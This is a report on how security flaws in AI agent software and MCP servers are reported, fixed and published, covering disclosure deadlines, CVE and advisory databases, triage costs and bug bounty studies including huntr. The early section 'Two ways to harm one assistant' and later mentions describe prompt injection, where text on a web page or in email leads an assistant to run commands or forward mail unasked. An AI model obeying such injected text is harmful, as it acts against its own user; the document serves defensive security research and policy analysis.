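# Incentives and bottlenecks in disclosing security flaws in AI agent software

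## How a flaw in agent software is reported, fixed and made public

In agent software, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may run commands, edit files, read web pages or send email. Agent software includes coding agents, the frameworks developers use to build agents, and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Much of this software is open source, and a project's maintainer is often an unpaid volunteer.

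Someone who finds a security flaw in agent software usually tells the developer privately and publishes the details after a fix or an agreed deadline, commonly 90 days. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, point out that the practice assumes flaws are hard to find, so nobody else is likely to find a reported flaw before the fix is out. That assumption is weaker than it used to be. By their count, organisations published 89,749 vulnerability records for software of all kinds from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

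### Two ways to harm one assistant

An AI assistant might be able to read web pages and run commands on its user's computer. When the user asks for a summary of a page, the model picks the page-reading tool and fills in the address. The tool fetches the page and returns the text to the model, which then chooses the next step.

The page-reading tool could contain an ordinary coding flaw. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to plain formatted text. Its tool checked only that the web address was not empty. An attacker who could influence the address could make the server fetch pages from its own private network, which outsiders cannot normally reach. Web programmers knew about this kind of flaw, called server-side request forgery,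 long before language models existed. A contributor restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user later pointed out that the new check could still be bypassed.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text on a web page that the model treats as an instruction, and the assistant runs a command its user never asked for. This can happen even when the tool's code works as its developer intended, so the fix is less obvious than for an ordinary bug. The developer can require approval for each command or run commands in an isolated environment, but both make the assistant less useful.

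Injected text and coding flaws often combine: the text supplies an address or command that the flaw then lets through. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates flaws whose exploitation depends on the model, for instance on its choice of tool, from other flaws in the same kind of software. Across 20 combinations of coding agent and model, the model-dependent flaws were consistently harder and costlier to repair.

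Familiar coding errors nonetheless make up most of the public record. Of the 53 MCP server flaws that Shi and colleagues collected, 43 involved untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation, and 27 of those were command injection, where the input ends up inside a system command. Their sample came from a public database and from GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects. It therefore reflects what people chose to report and what others accepted as a flaw, which makes it a poor guide to how common prompt injection is.

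### From private report to fix

The reporter controls the first stage, because only the reporter knows about the flaw. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* broadly divides reporters into people with a direct connection to the project and people with an indirect one. A reporter may want public credit, a safer program to use, or money from a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. The reporter gives up time and, during the embargo (the period of secrecy), the chance to publish first.

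The reporter then has to get the report to the project. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* describes a private reporting form that a project's owners can switch on. If they haven't, the reporter looks for a security policy with contact details. If there isn't one, the reporter publicly asks for a contact without describing the flaw. A report sent through the form can still go unnoticed. GitHub's documentation says maintainers are notified immediately, but GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* says notifications are off by default.

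Maintainers triage each report, deciding whether it is real, whether it is a security matter and how urgent it is. A private report gives them time to repair the program before attackers learn of the flaw, but the work often takes up their evenings or time meant for paid work. GitHub interviewed nine maintainers in 2020 and 2021 for *An analysis on developer-security researcher interactions in the vulnerability disclosure process*. Most thought 90 days was a fair deadline, though they wanted flexibility. One said the first reaction to a report was to ask, "Should I drop my professional work to fix it?" Nine people, some recruited through GitHub's own programmes, cannot represent all maintainers, and the interviews predate the surge in AI-assisted reports.

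The maintainers also control the fix. GitHub lets them open a draft advisory, discuss the flaw there with the reporter and prepare the repair in a temporary private copy of the code. Far fewer people write fixes than report flaws. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,086 credits for reporting a flaw and 602 for writing a fix. The median reporter had 16 followers on GitHub and the median fix-writer about 94, which the researchers interpret as a sign that projects need to trust someone before letting them change security-critical code. Flaws reported by outsiders therefore usually have to wait for an insider to fix them.

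The average fix in Shi and colleagues' sample changed about 204 lines of code across three files, and 4 of 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable. Agent frameworks are prone to incomplete fixes because several routes lead to the same sensitive operation. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) gives the example of PraisonAI, an agent framework, where a patch could close the reported route but leave another route to the same operation open while the advisory still read "fixed".

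GitHub considers it acceptable for a reporter to publish a flaw if the maintainers never answer or ask for too long a delay. The threat of publication gives reporters most of their leverage. Users carry much of the risk either way. During the embargo, they run a program whose flaw they cannot know about, and if the reporter publishes before there is a fix, attackers know about the flaw too.

### Numbers, advisories and databases

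A CVE number publicly identifies one vulnerability, so that developers, security teams and scanning tools can all refer to it in the same way. The CVE Program authorises software suppliers, research groups and others to issue the numbers. GitHub is one of these issuers and usually reviews a maintainer's request for a number within 72 hours, according to its *Repository security advisories*. MITRE, which maintains the programme, is an issuer of last resort but does not coordinate the disclosure.

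The issuer whose remit fits best, often the product's supplier, has the right of first refusal over assigning a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, this right is weak once a flaw is public. If the supplier declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, direct another issuer to assign a number. The supplier has a stronger position before publication, because if it determines that no vulnerability exists, whoever wants the number has to open a dispute. A company that regards a prompt injection as expected behaviour can therefore delay a number for as long as the reporter doesn't make the flaw public.

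The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. Organizations that issue CVE identifiers may not accept or reject a case solely because the technology is AI. They should not normally treat bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. On a plain reading, slipping text past a prompt-injection filter would rarely qualify for an identifier by itself, but making the assistant run a forbidden command might.

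Issuers should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix exists, so counting CVE numbers doesn't show how many flaws have been fixed. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reported prompt injection flaws in email agents to 67 vendors. Twenty-two acknowledged them, and the work led to 16 CVE numbers, but the flaws they covered were still unfixed when the study appeared.

The number usually comes with two labels. The first gives the type of flaw, using CWE, a standard catalogue of programming weaknesses. The Markdownify flaw, for example, is classed as server-side request forgery. The second gives the flaw's severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Whoever scores the flaw answers fixed questions, such as how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must take part. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, with a label from low to critical.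 The basic score does not take into account how many people use the program.

Once the fix is ready, the maintainer publishes the GitHub security advisory, which lists the affected package and versions, the severity and the fix. GitHub's curators then review it for the GitHub Advisory Database. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), they match the flaw to the right package, check the version numbers against the release history and look for duplicates. Reviewing a complete advisory takes a few minutes, but if information is missing, a curator may have to search old code changes to work out which versions are affected.

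Dependabot, GitHub's alert service, relies on reviewed advisories to warn projects that use a vulnerable package. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that the database held 35,774 reviewed advisories by 23 September 2026. Of these, 10,492 dated from that year, roughly three times the total for any of the previous three years. Segal and colleagues found that GitHub had reviewed about 8% of 288,604 advisories by August 2025. Many of the unreviewed advisories concern software outside the package systems GitHub supports.

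NIST, the US government's standards agency, runs a separate catalogue called the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). New CVE records typically arrive there within an hour, and NIST staff may then add a weakness type, a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the agency now adds these details only for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software in federal use and flaws in a category of critical software. A flaw in a hobbyist's MCP server could easily fall outside all three groups, leaving its record with only the details that the CVE's issuer supplied.

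The last step is for users to install the fixed version. If an advisory is published without one, users receive an alert but have nothing safe to install. Even when a fix is available, installation can be slow. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which patches for desktop programs took more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

### What triage costs

The burden on maintainers depends on how many reports arrive and on the confirmed rate, the share of them that prove to be real vulnerabilities. For triage alone:

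hours per confirmed flaw = hours per report ÷ confirmed rate

If each report takes four hours to check, maintainers spend about 27 hours checking reports for each real flaw when 15% of reports are confirmed, and 80 hours when 5% are. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, reported roughly these rates before and during 2025, respectively. The formula leaves out the time needed to write a fix and uses the same checking time for every report. In practice, a maintainer can dismiss a sloppy report in minutes, while a plausible false report may take longer than a true one because the maintainer keeps trying to reproduce a flaw that doesn't exist.

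Reports can also arrive faster than maintainers can check them. If 20 arrive each week and the maintainers can check five, the backlog grows by 15 a week, reaching 150 after ten weeks and 780 after a year. At four hours per check, five checks take 20 hours a week, and checking all 20 reports would take 80.

If the maintainers read reports in order of arrival, a report sent after five weeks has 75 others ahead of it and waits 15 weeks for its first reading. The usual disclosure deadline is 90 days, or just under 13 weeks, so the reporter could publish before anyone has opened the report. At a 15% confirmed rate, about 11 of the 75 reports ahead of it describe real flaws, and nobody knows which. Sorting by apparent severity would help if the severity claims are honest. Better reports shrink the backlog only if they are also quicker to check, and each additional real flaw adds repair work.

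### Three measures of delay

Studies of disclosure use similar words for different intervals. An invented timeline for the web-reading assistant separates them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Developer releases the vulnerable version |
| 1 June | Reporter sends a private report |
| 11 June | Maintainer confirms the flaw |
| 11 July | Maintainer releases a fixed version |
| 14 July | Maintainer publishes the advisory |
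| 4 August | GitHub completes its review |

Studies measure response time from the report to either the developer's decision (10 days in this case) or the fix (40 days). The exposure window runs from the release of the vulnerable version to the release of the fixed one, which is 132 days here. It can last for years even if the developer answers the report within a day. Publication delay is the time information takes to reach a database, which is 21 days counted from the advisory or 24 counted from the fix.

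Response times have been fairly steady despite the surge in reports. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws to vendors with a 120-day deadline. The median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. But these medians cover only flaws that vendors fixed. In the programmes they compared that sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, only 5 to 26% of the reports had led to a fix.

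For MCP servers, Shi and colleagues found an average of 37.3 days from the first public report to the fix, not counting any earlier private correspondence. They also give an "exposure time" of 92.3 days for unfixed flaws, measured from the public report to the end of their data collection, which differs from the exposure window defined above. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) comes closer to measuring that window, because it records when the earliest affected version and the patched version were released.

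Segal and colleagues measured the delay from first publication to GitHub's review and the delay from patch to review. The second delay is dangerous because the fix is already public, so attackers can study it to work out the flaw, while users who depend on automatic alerts may not yet know they need to update.

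## What earlier research found about bounties and disclosure deadlines

Most research on disclosure deadlines and bug bounties concerns ordinary software such as web browsers, operating systems and programming languages. Economists were studying deadlines by the early 2000s, and large bounty programmes have since produced public records that researchers can analyse. Nearly all of this work was done when finding a flaw and writing it up took a skilled person hours or days. The results about how vendors behave may well apply to agent software, but the results about reporters depend heavily on how much skilled work a report takes.

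### Do deadlines make vendors patch sooner?

A software vendor pays for writing a patch, while its customers suffer much of the harm from an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that then chooses when to patch. Without a deadline, the vendor typically patches later than is best for society. A shorter period of secrecy pushes the vendor to patch sooner, but if the vendor misses the deadline, attackers learn about the flaw before users have a patch. Giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

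Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested how publishing a flaw affects patching, using records from CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. Publication made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate publication brought patches forward by almost 29 days. The 2010 journal version reported that publication raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower when CERT/CC had not handled the flaw, perhaps because the centre communicated better with them.

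Flaws that become public early may differ in other ways from flaws that stay secret. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, used data the team had released to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched. The raw curves conflicted with the belief that publication speeds up patching. A regression that adjusts for severity and vendor can reverse a raw comparison, but only if it adjusts for the right things. The estimates also measure the effect of publication itself rather than the threat of it. When a deadline works, the vendor patches the flaw before publication, so researchers have to infer the effect of the threat from what vendors do after a flaw becomes public.

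Commercial vendors have a financial reason to avoid that outcome. Telang and Wattal (2005) found in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when a flaw was announced, and by more if no patch was ready. Unpaid maintainers don't face this financial pressure. Publication may still embarrass their project, but it doesn't give them more free time, so these estimates are a poor guide to how volunteers respond to deadlines.

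### What outsiders found in Chromium

A bounty is most useful if outsiders find flaws that the developer's staff would miss, and find them before attackers do. Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, examined 21,422 security reports from 2008 to 2021 on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Google has paid outsiders for reporting Chromium flaws since January 2010. Of the valid reports, 9,537 came from outsiders, 4,127 from Google's staff and 7,505 from its automated tools.

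Outsiders and staff reported different mixes of flaws. In the stable release, the version that ordinary users run, errors in handling memory buffers made up 43% of staff reports and 22% of outsiders' reports. A larger share of outsiders' reports concerned the user interface, and a smaller share concerned high-severity flaws. The researchers also found evidence that attackers had exploited 170 of the flaws. Outsiders had reported 92 of these, though the count doesn't show who found them first.

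These differences suggest that outsiders complement the staff, but they don't show what effect the bounties had. There was no version of Chromium without a bounty for comparison, and some outsiders would have reported flaws anyway, for credit or to protect users. A change in the size of rewards gives better evidence. In July 2024, Google raised its rewards by up to 200% for flaws with the greatest impact. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team that included Google researchers, found that Google received more high-value reports after the increase. Some came from experienced reporters who shifted their attention and some from people new to the programme.

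The Chromium records also help test the assumption behind embargoes that nobody else will soon find a reported flaw. Around 10% of the flaws were reported again at least once. Sivagnanam and colleagues fitted a curve to the daily chance that someone rediscovers a flaw before its fix is released. The chance falls from about 2% on the first day after the report to 0.2% on the tenth and 0.06% on the thirtieth. The daily chances add up to roughly 9% over 90 days, with more than half of that in the first ten. Rediscovery may be concentrated early because a new tool or newly released code leads several people to the same flaw at about the same time. On the fitted curve, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 45 would lower the chance of rediscovery by only about one percentage point.

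In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues extended the work to 25,358 Chromium reports and 6,066 Firefox reports. In stable releases, reporters rediscovered 8.6% of Chromium flaws and 9.3% of Firefox flaws. In Firefox's development versions, where patches took 103 days on average, they rediscovered 12.4%.

Neither study can count attackers who rediscover a flaw and keep quiet. The rediscovery rates also come from searches by people and conventional testing tools. If many reporters run similar language models over the same code, rediscovery should become more common.

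### What a bounty did to Python's maintainers

The Internet Bug Bounty, which Microsoft, Facebook and the bounty platform HackerOne started in November 2013, paid $500 to $5,000 for previously unknown security flaws in widely used open-source software. An independent panel chose the programming language Python for the first round without telling its maintainers in advance. The maintainers judged the reports, so they did not claim rewards themselves. This allowed Zhou, Hui and Kwon to study how a bounty affected people it didn't pay in *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (2026).

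The researchers compared Python's maintainers with maintainers of Java, a language outside the programme, from January 2012 to December 2019. The main analysis used 75 pairs of maintainers with similar earlier records. After the bounty began, Python maintainers filed 48% fewer bug reports and 38% fewer enhancement reports, which propose new features, relative to the Java group. Without the comparison to Java, their reports fell by 29% and 23%. Outsiders filed more bug reports, which kept the total roughly stable, but they did not make up for the lost enhancement reports.

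Zhou and colleagues argue that bugs became harder to find, so maintainers hunted for them less and lost a way of learning what to improve. After the bounty began, maintainers filed fewer bug reports prompted by Python's automated testing system, which fits the claim that they hunted for bugs less. The evidence that bug-hunting helped them learn what to improve is less direct. When the testing system produced more errors, maintainers tended to file more bug reports and enhancement reports. In a survey, most respondents thought that one kind of report helped with the other, but only 13 maintainers replied.

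Python was the only project in the study that received the bounty, so another change in Python around 2013 could explain part of the fall. The results were similar when the researchers used maintainers of Python's add-on libraries as the comparison group, which makes some explanations of this kind less likely. The size of the effect is still a little surprising, because the bounty paid only for security flaws, while the study counted bug reports of many kinds.

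The number of outsiders' bug reports that each maintainer took on did not rise significantly, so the researchers found no sign that the bounty had overwhelmed maintainers. But this measure counts only reports that a maintainer was assigned to or linked a code change to, so it could miss time spent reading and rejecting bad reports. The payment process may also have discouraged careless claims. In an example from Zhou and colleagues' online appendix, a user reported a flaw to Python on 1 October 2016, claimed the bounty from HackerOne ten days later, after a maintainer had written a fix, and received $1,000 two months after that.

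### Paying for the fix as well as the find

In volunteer projects, the person who checks and fixes the flaws reported through a bounty often receives none of the money. *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a report by Ellis and Bollampalli that Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund presented in September 2024, examined the opportunities and risks of bounties for free and open-source software. They used GitHub data on maintenance and security, HackerOne data on the Internet Bug Bounty, and interviews with maintainers and bounty participants.

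The German programme, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, pays reporters a bounty for each responsibly disclosed flaw and pays the project a separate "fix bounty" once it repairs the flaw, according to the agency's *Sovereign Tech Resilience FAQ*. YesWeHack, a bounty platform, invites reporters and helps with triage. The project receives no other payment, so its maintainers are unpaid for time spent on reports that turn out to be wrong.

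Reviewing reports that are not accepted can take considerable time. The European Commission's EU-FOSSA 2 project funded bounties for open-source software that European institutions use. Intigriti's *End of the EU-FOSSA 2 bug bounty program for open source software* gives results for the nine programmes that the platform handled with the consultancy Deloitte. Reporters submitted 249 bugs, and the programmes accepted 57 of them, or 23%. Payments totalled €111,470, about €1,960 per accepted bug, and reporters earned a 20% bonus if the project accepted their proposed fix. Some of the other 192 reports may have been duplicates of real flaws, but at four hours each, they would still have taken 768 hours to review.

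### When is a report worth sending?

A simple model with invented figures shows how much depends on the cost of producing a report. Suppose that an accepted report earns a reward *b*, that producing it costs *c* in time and tools, and that the project accepts it with probability *p*. A reporter who cares only about money gains on average by sending it when *pb* is greater than *c*, or:

p > c / b

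A report that costs $200 and earns $500 if accepted is worth sending when its chance of acceptance is above 40%. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $2, the threshold falls to 0.4%, or one accepted report in 250.

This calculation leaves out the maintainers' time. At four hours per check, they spend 10 hours for each confirmed flaw if 40% of reports are real, and 1,000 hours if 0.4% are. Many reports will be well above the threshold, but a reporter who ignores the maintainers' time has no reason to hold back the ones just above it.

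A project could ask for a deposit *d*, which it returns if it accepts the report and keeps if it doesn't. The reporter's expected gain becomes *pb* − (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*, so the report is worth sending when:

p > (c + d) / (b + d)

| Cost of producing the report | Threshold with no deposit | Threshold with a $50 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 40% | 45.5% |
| $2 | 0.4% | 9.5% |

The deposit barely changes the decision for an expensive report, but it makes the threshold for a cheap one more than 20 times higher.

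Reporters also value non-cash rewards. A CVE record that credits them can help them find work, and bounty points can give them access to private programmes. In the model, these rewards add to *b*. Someone who values a CVE credit at $100 would send a report that costs $2 with any chance above 2%, even if the project paid nothing. Removing the cash therefore raises the threshold for cheap reports but leaves it far below 40%.

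The model also assumes that the only alternative to reporting a flaw is doing nothing. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (2026), a theoretical study of when bounties benefit a firm, allows for hackers who might exploit the flaw for profit instead.

### Reputation scores, deposits and newcomers

Bug reporters can check a finding before sending it, but the project bears much of the cost if they don't. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags analysed this mismatch in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016). They modelled existing remedies, such as limiting how many reports a person may send or requiring a minimum level of accuracy. They also proposed a scheme that lets reporters put different amounts of effort into checking, since a uniform rule can be inefficient when reporters' skills and costs differ.

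HackerOne uses reputation points to penalise reporters for rejected reports. A reporter gains 7 points for a valid report, loses 5 if the programme closes the report as not applicable and loses 10 for spam. The platform also calculates a "signal" score, the reporter's average points per report, and programmes can set a minimum signal for reporters to submit freely.

If all of someone's reports are either valid or not applicable, about 42% must be valid to keep their average above zero. Unlike the threshold in the money model, this figure doesn't fall when reports become cheaper to produce. But the average matters only to people who care about their record, and someone with a bad score may be able to start again under another name. Programmes can also close a weak report as "informative", which deducts no points.

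The main objection to scores and deposits is that they also shut out capable newcomers. Scores are of little use for judging first-time reporters, who can make up much of a project's outside help. Zhou and colleagues counted 9,668 outsiders who had filed at least one bug or enhancement report for Python before 2020, and 7,514 of them had filed only one. Most were probably not reporting security flaws, but a rule that favoured people with long records would have disadvantaged nearly all of them. HackerOne partly addresses this by letting people below a programme's minimum signal submit a limited number of trial reports.

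Deposits favour people who can afford to lose them and who know how a project judges reports. In the example above, a deposit would stop a careful reporter with a 43% chance of acceptance from sending a $200 report. The problem is worse when developers and reporters disagree about what counts as a flaw, as they often do with prompt injection. A reporter could describe the behaviour correctly and still lose the deposit because the developer considers it intended. Projects could refund deposits for honest mistakes, but maintainers would then have to decide which mistakes were honest, adding to the triage work that deposits are supposed to reduce.

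## A bounty platform for open-source AI tools, 2023 to 2025

The huntr platform combined several of these incentives for open-source AI software. It paid people who found flaws and people who fixed them, ranked reporters by points and published reports on a deadline. Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 for open-source projects of any kind, and by Protect AI's account it was the world's fifth-largest issuer of CVE numbers in 2022. Protect AI, which sells security products for AI systems, bought huntr in August 2023 and limited it to AI projects. Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, bought Protect AI in July 2025, and huntr stopped taking reports on open-source software in June 2026.

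Bounties on non-AI projects lapsed unless the report had passed validation by 30 November 2023. Ordinary coding flaws still qualified if they affected AI systems, but huntr told users it might pay up to ten times the bounty for flaws that let an attacker read or alter a model or its training data. This favoured flaws in machine-learning libraries and model servers over flaws in agents. An attacker who makes an AI assistant forward its user's email, for example, does not read or alter the model or its training data. Even so, the platform included agent frameworks such as LangChain, one of the best known.

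### How huntr handled a report

Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, as they stood in September 2025, a reporter filled in a private form and huntr invited the project's maintainer to judge the report. The reporter had to include a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone could exploit the flaw in realistic conditions. If the maintainer confirmed the flaw, the reporter earned a bounty and huntr could assign a CVE number. If the maintainer didn't respond, huntr's staff judged the report within 45 days. Huntr queued every report for publication 90 days after its creation, though maintainers could ask for more time.

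Because staff could confirm a flaw, a reporter could be paid even if the maintainer never opened the report. This made it worthwhile to examine neglected projects, which may need the attention most, but gave reporters little reason to prefer projects that were likely to fix what they found. A maintainer who didn't respond avoided triage but had less time to fix the flaw, because the 90 days began when the report was created. If staff confirmed the flaw on day 45, only 45 days remained.

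Staff were also supposed to be stricter when they judged alone. If a report's real-world impact was unclear, they marked it as informative, and it earned no bounty. The guidelines list types of flaw that would probably get this label unless a maintainer asked for validation. These include command injection in a locally installed library, if nobody could exploit it remotely, and limited server-side request forgery.

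Both exclusions matter for agent tools. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, and command injection accounted for about half of the MCP server flaws that Shi and colleagues collected. An attacker who can supply input to an ordinary local program often already has access to the machine. But an agent can pass text from a web page to a local tool, so an outsider may be able to reach a flaw that looks purely local. A reporter could argue that such a flaw is remotely exploitable, but would have to persuade huntr's staff or the maintainer before earning anything.

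Projects could narrow the scope further. LangChain's security policy made its core packages eligible for bounties but excluded its experimental code. Reports about the experimental code would be labelled "interesting or waste of time" and published without payment.

Under huntr's *Terms of Service*, whoever wrote an accepted fix could receive a bonus, usually 25% of the finder's bounty. Maintainers could earn this bonus but not a bounty for reporting flaws in their own projects, which removed the temptation to plant flaws and then report them. The bonus was often small. Cyata, a security company that found a serious flaw in LangChain, wrote that huntr's bounties for the framework had never exceeded $125 before Cyata received $4,000. The usual bonus on a $125 bounty would be about $31.

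The terms also gave huntr exclusive control of a report during the disclosure period. A reporter who contacted the maintainer through another channel without huntr's agreement forfeited the bounty and risked losing their account. This prevented people from collecting twice for the same flaw, but it also penalised them for using the channel that a project monitored. The Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* explains that the foundation had considered huntr reports only as a courtesy, because they bypassed its own disclosure process, and eventually stopped accepting them.

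### What points were worth

Reporters earned points for valid reports, which determined their place on quarterly and all-time leaderboards. Huntr said in 2023 that it heavily penalised people who sent spam or low-quality reports. It also planned to let maintainers block reporters whose reputation fell below a chosen threshold, in which case points would have affected whom reporters could submit to as well as their rank. Neither the guidelines nor the terms gave points a cash value. Points and ranks carried over after the 2023 purchase, which gave reporters with a record on the old platform a reason to stay.

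Huntr's *Spotlight on taiphung217* is an interview with Phung Van Tai, a security engineer in Vietnam who reached the top of the quarterly leaderboard after five months of work on AI projects. He had previously reported flaws through GitHub advisories or to MITRE. He moved most of his reports to huntr because he could earn bounties, get CVE numbers and work with maintainers in one place. The interview is promotional and its subject is unusually successful, so it is weak evidence of how typical reporters respond to these rewards.

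Phung studied published reports on a project and looked for similar flaws elsewhere in its code. After about three days on MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, he found a way to reach files outside the permitted folder. He held back the report for two more days while he worked out how to use the flaw to run code on the server. The report then showed the impact much more clearly, but the maintainers received it two days later.

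Cash alone would rarely have justified five days' work, at least before the purchase. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*, recorded the payments in 1,000 bounty reports on open-source software of all kinds. Finders received an average of $57 for flaws with a CVE number and $55 for those without. The average payments for fixes were about $5 and $9 respectively, and 234 reports offered nothing for a fix. At those averages, a maintainer who spent four hours on a report would have earned between $1.20 and $2.30 an hour.

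At a bounty of $55, a report that costs $2 to produce is worth sending if its chance of acceptance is above 3.6%. The low average bounty therefore did little to discourage cheap reports, but it made careful ones hard to justify for the money alone.

### What 6,427 reports show

*Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) presents preliminary results from 6,427 huntr reports. The collection contained up to 100 of the most recent reports for each project, including reports that maintainers had rejected or not yet judged. The AI projects were those with reports on huntr's public activity page between 30 September 2023 and 25 February 2025, plus projects on its bounties page. The other projects had reports dated between September 2021 and September 2023.

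Most of the common flaws in AI projects were familiar from other software. Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, made up 11.3%, followed by improper access control at 7.6%, denial of service at 5.9% and command injection at 5.5%. The researchers note that some of these types are missing from expert lists of machine-learning risks. Huntr's rules and its reporters' background may partly explain why these flaws were common. The rules required a flaw in the project's code and a working demonstration, and the reporters had learned their skills on ordinary software.

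About 72% of the AI flaws were rated high or critical in severity. The share was 43% in the earlier study by Ayala and colleagues, which covered 4,033 reports from huntr and HackerOne on open-source software of all kinds. AI projects may have worse flaws. But huntr also offered larger rewards for serious flaws after the purchase and screened out many minor ones, so the share of serious flaws among those published would probably have risen even if the code had been equally safe.

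### Did AI projects take longer to respond?

AI reports took an average of 85.7 days to review. Ayala and Garcia used the earlier study as their baseline and found that these reports took significantly longer than reports on other projects. The table groups the published figures into broader bands, and its baseline column combines reports with and without CVE numbers.

| Time from report to closure | AI projects | General open-source projects |
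|---|---|---|
| Up to one month | 3.3% | 65% |
| One to three months | 81.5% | 18% |
| More than three months | 15.4% | 17% |

About the same share of reports took more than three months in both groups, but quick closures almost disappeared. If AI flaws were simply harder to understand or repair, very slow cases should also have become more common. The concentration of closures between one and three months looks more like the effect of a common deadline.

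Two Huntr deadlines, staff validation by day 45 and publication at day 90, could explain why 81.5% of reports closed in the middle band. The overall average of 85.7 days suggests that most of these reports probably closed well after the staff deadline and fairly close to the publication date. Even if every slower report took as long as its band allows, the middle group must have averaged at least about 60 days to produce that overall average. With more typical values for the other bands, the middle group averages about 74 days.

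The researchers' data suggest the same. They collected the dates of each report and its disclosure, so their "review turnaround" may largely measure how long huntr kept a report private. A maintainer could have confirmed a flaw in the first week and still have had a turnaround of 90 days. Huntr's *langchain-ai / langchain*, the project's page on the platform in mid-2025, listed the stages separately, with 18 days for review and 77 for a fix. One project can't represent the rest, but a single interval would have hidden the difference between its two stages.

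The baseline is also flawed. It mixes two platforms, and its HackerOne reports go back to 2015. It contains only reports that someone had reviewed and published, because platforms generally keep unreviewed reports private. A report that a maintainer ignored for two years would therefore be missing, which makes general open-source projects look faster than they were. The dates of maintainers' first replies to all reports on both sides would answer the question better than the published figures.

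### Why the fix rates are hard to compare

Ayala and Garcia found that maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI flaws that had a severity rating, against 99.7% of the flaws in other projects. They interpret the gap as a sign that AI flaws are more complex to patch. The summary panel on their poster overstates the gap by giving the unfixed share of non-AI flaws as 0.03%, when a fix rate of 99.7% leaves 0.3% unfixed.

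The purchase separates the two groups, and huntr changed its publication practice at about the same time. Ayala and colleagues write that under the older process, reported flaws stayed private until maintainers provided fixes. After the purchase, huntr announced that one of its first goals was to be able to publish reports when a maintainer was uncooperative or unresponsive. Its later guidelines queued reports for publication after 90 days, whether or not there was a fix.

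This change could create a large gap even if maintainers behaved the same way. Suppose that reporters find 1,000 real flaws under each system and maintainers fix 500 of them. Publishing only the fixed flaws would show 500 reports and a fix rate of 100%, while publishing everything after 90 days would show 1,000 reports and a fix rate of 50%. These rates are close to the two figures on the poster.

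Some of the AI flaws may also have been fixed without huntr's knowledge, because huntr relied on the maintainer or reporter to send it the code change, and a maintainer who ignored its messages might not have done so. If the researchers took their fix data from huntr's pages, they would have counted such a flaw as unfixed. Maintainers had also had less time to fix recently reported flaws, and the limit of 100 per project favoured recent reports in the busiest projects.

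The 50.5% figure is still worrying because, even if it misses some repairs, many flaws were probably public with no fix available, and a published huntr report usually contains a demonstration that an attacker can copy. But the figure can't show that AI maintainers were worse at fixing flaws than other maintainers. A fairer test would compare AI and non-AI projects that used huntr before the purchase, including the reports that remained private.

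### Numbers that never reached the NVD

Of the AI flaws with CVE numbers, 44.4% were missing from the NVD. In the general disclosure study, the NVD lacked only 24 of the 1,647 CVE numbers attached to bounty reports, or 1.5%. Ayala and Garcia partly blame the missing AI records on the NVD's troubles in 2024, when NIST fell behind. But NIST's backlog mainly concerned the details that its staff add to records, so records that are missing altogether may never have been sent.

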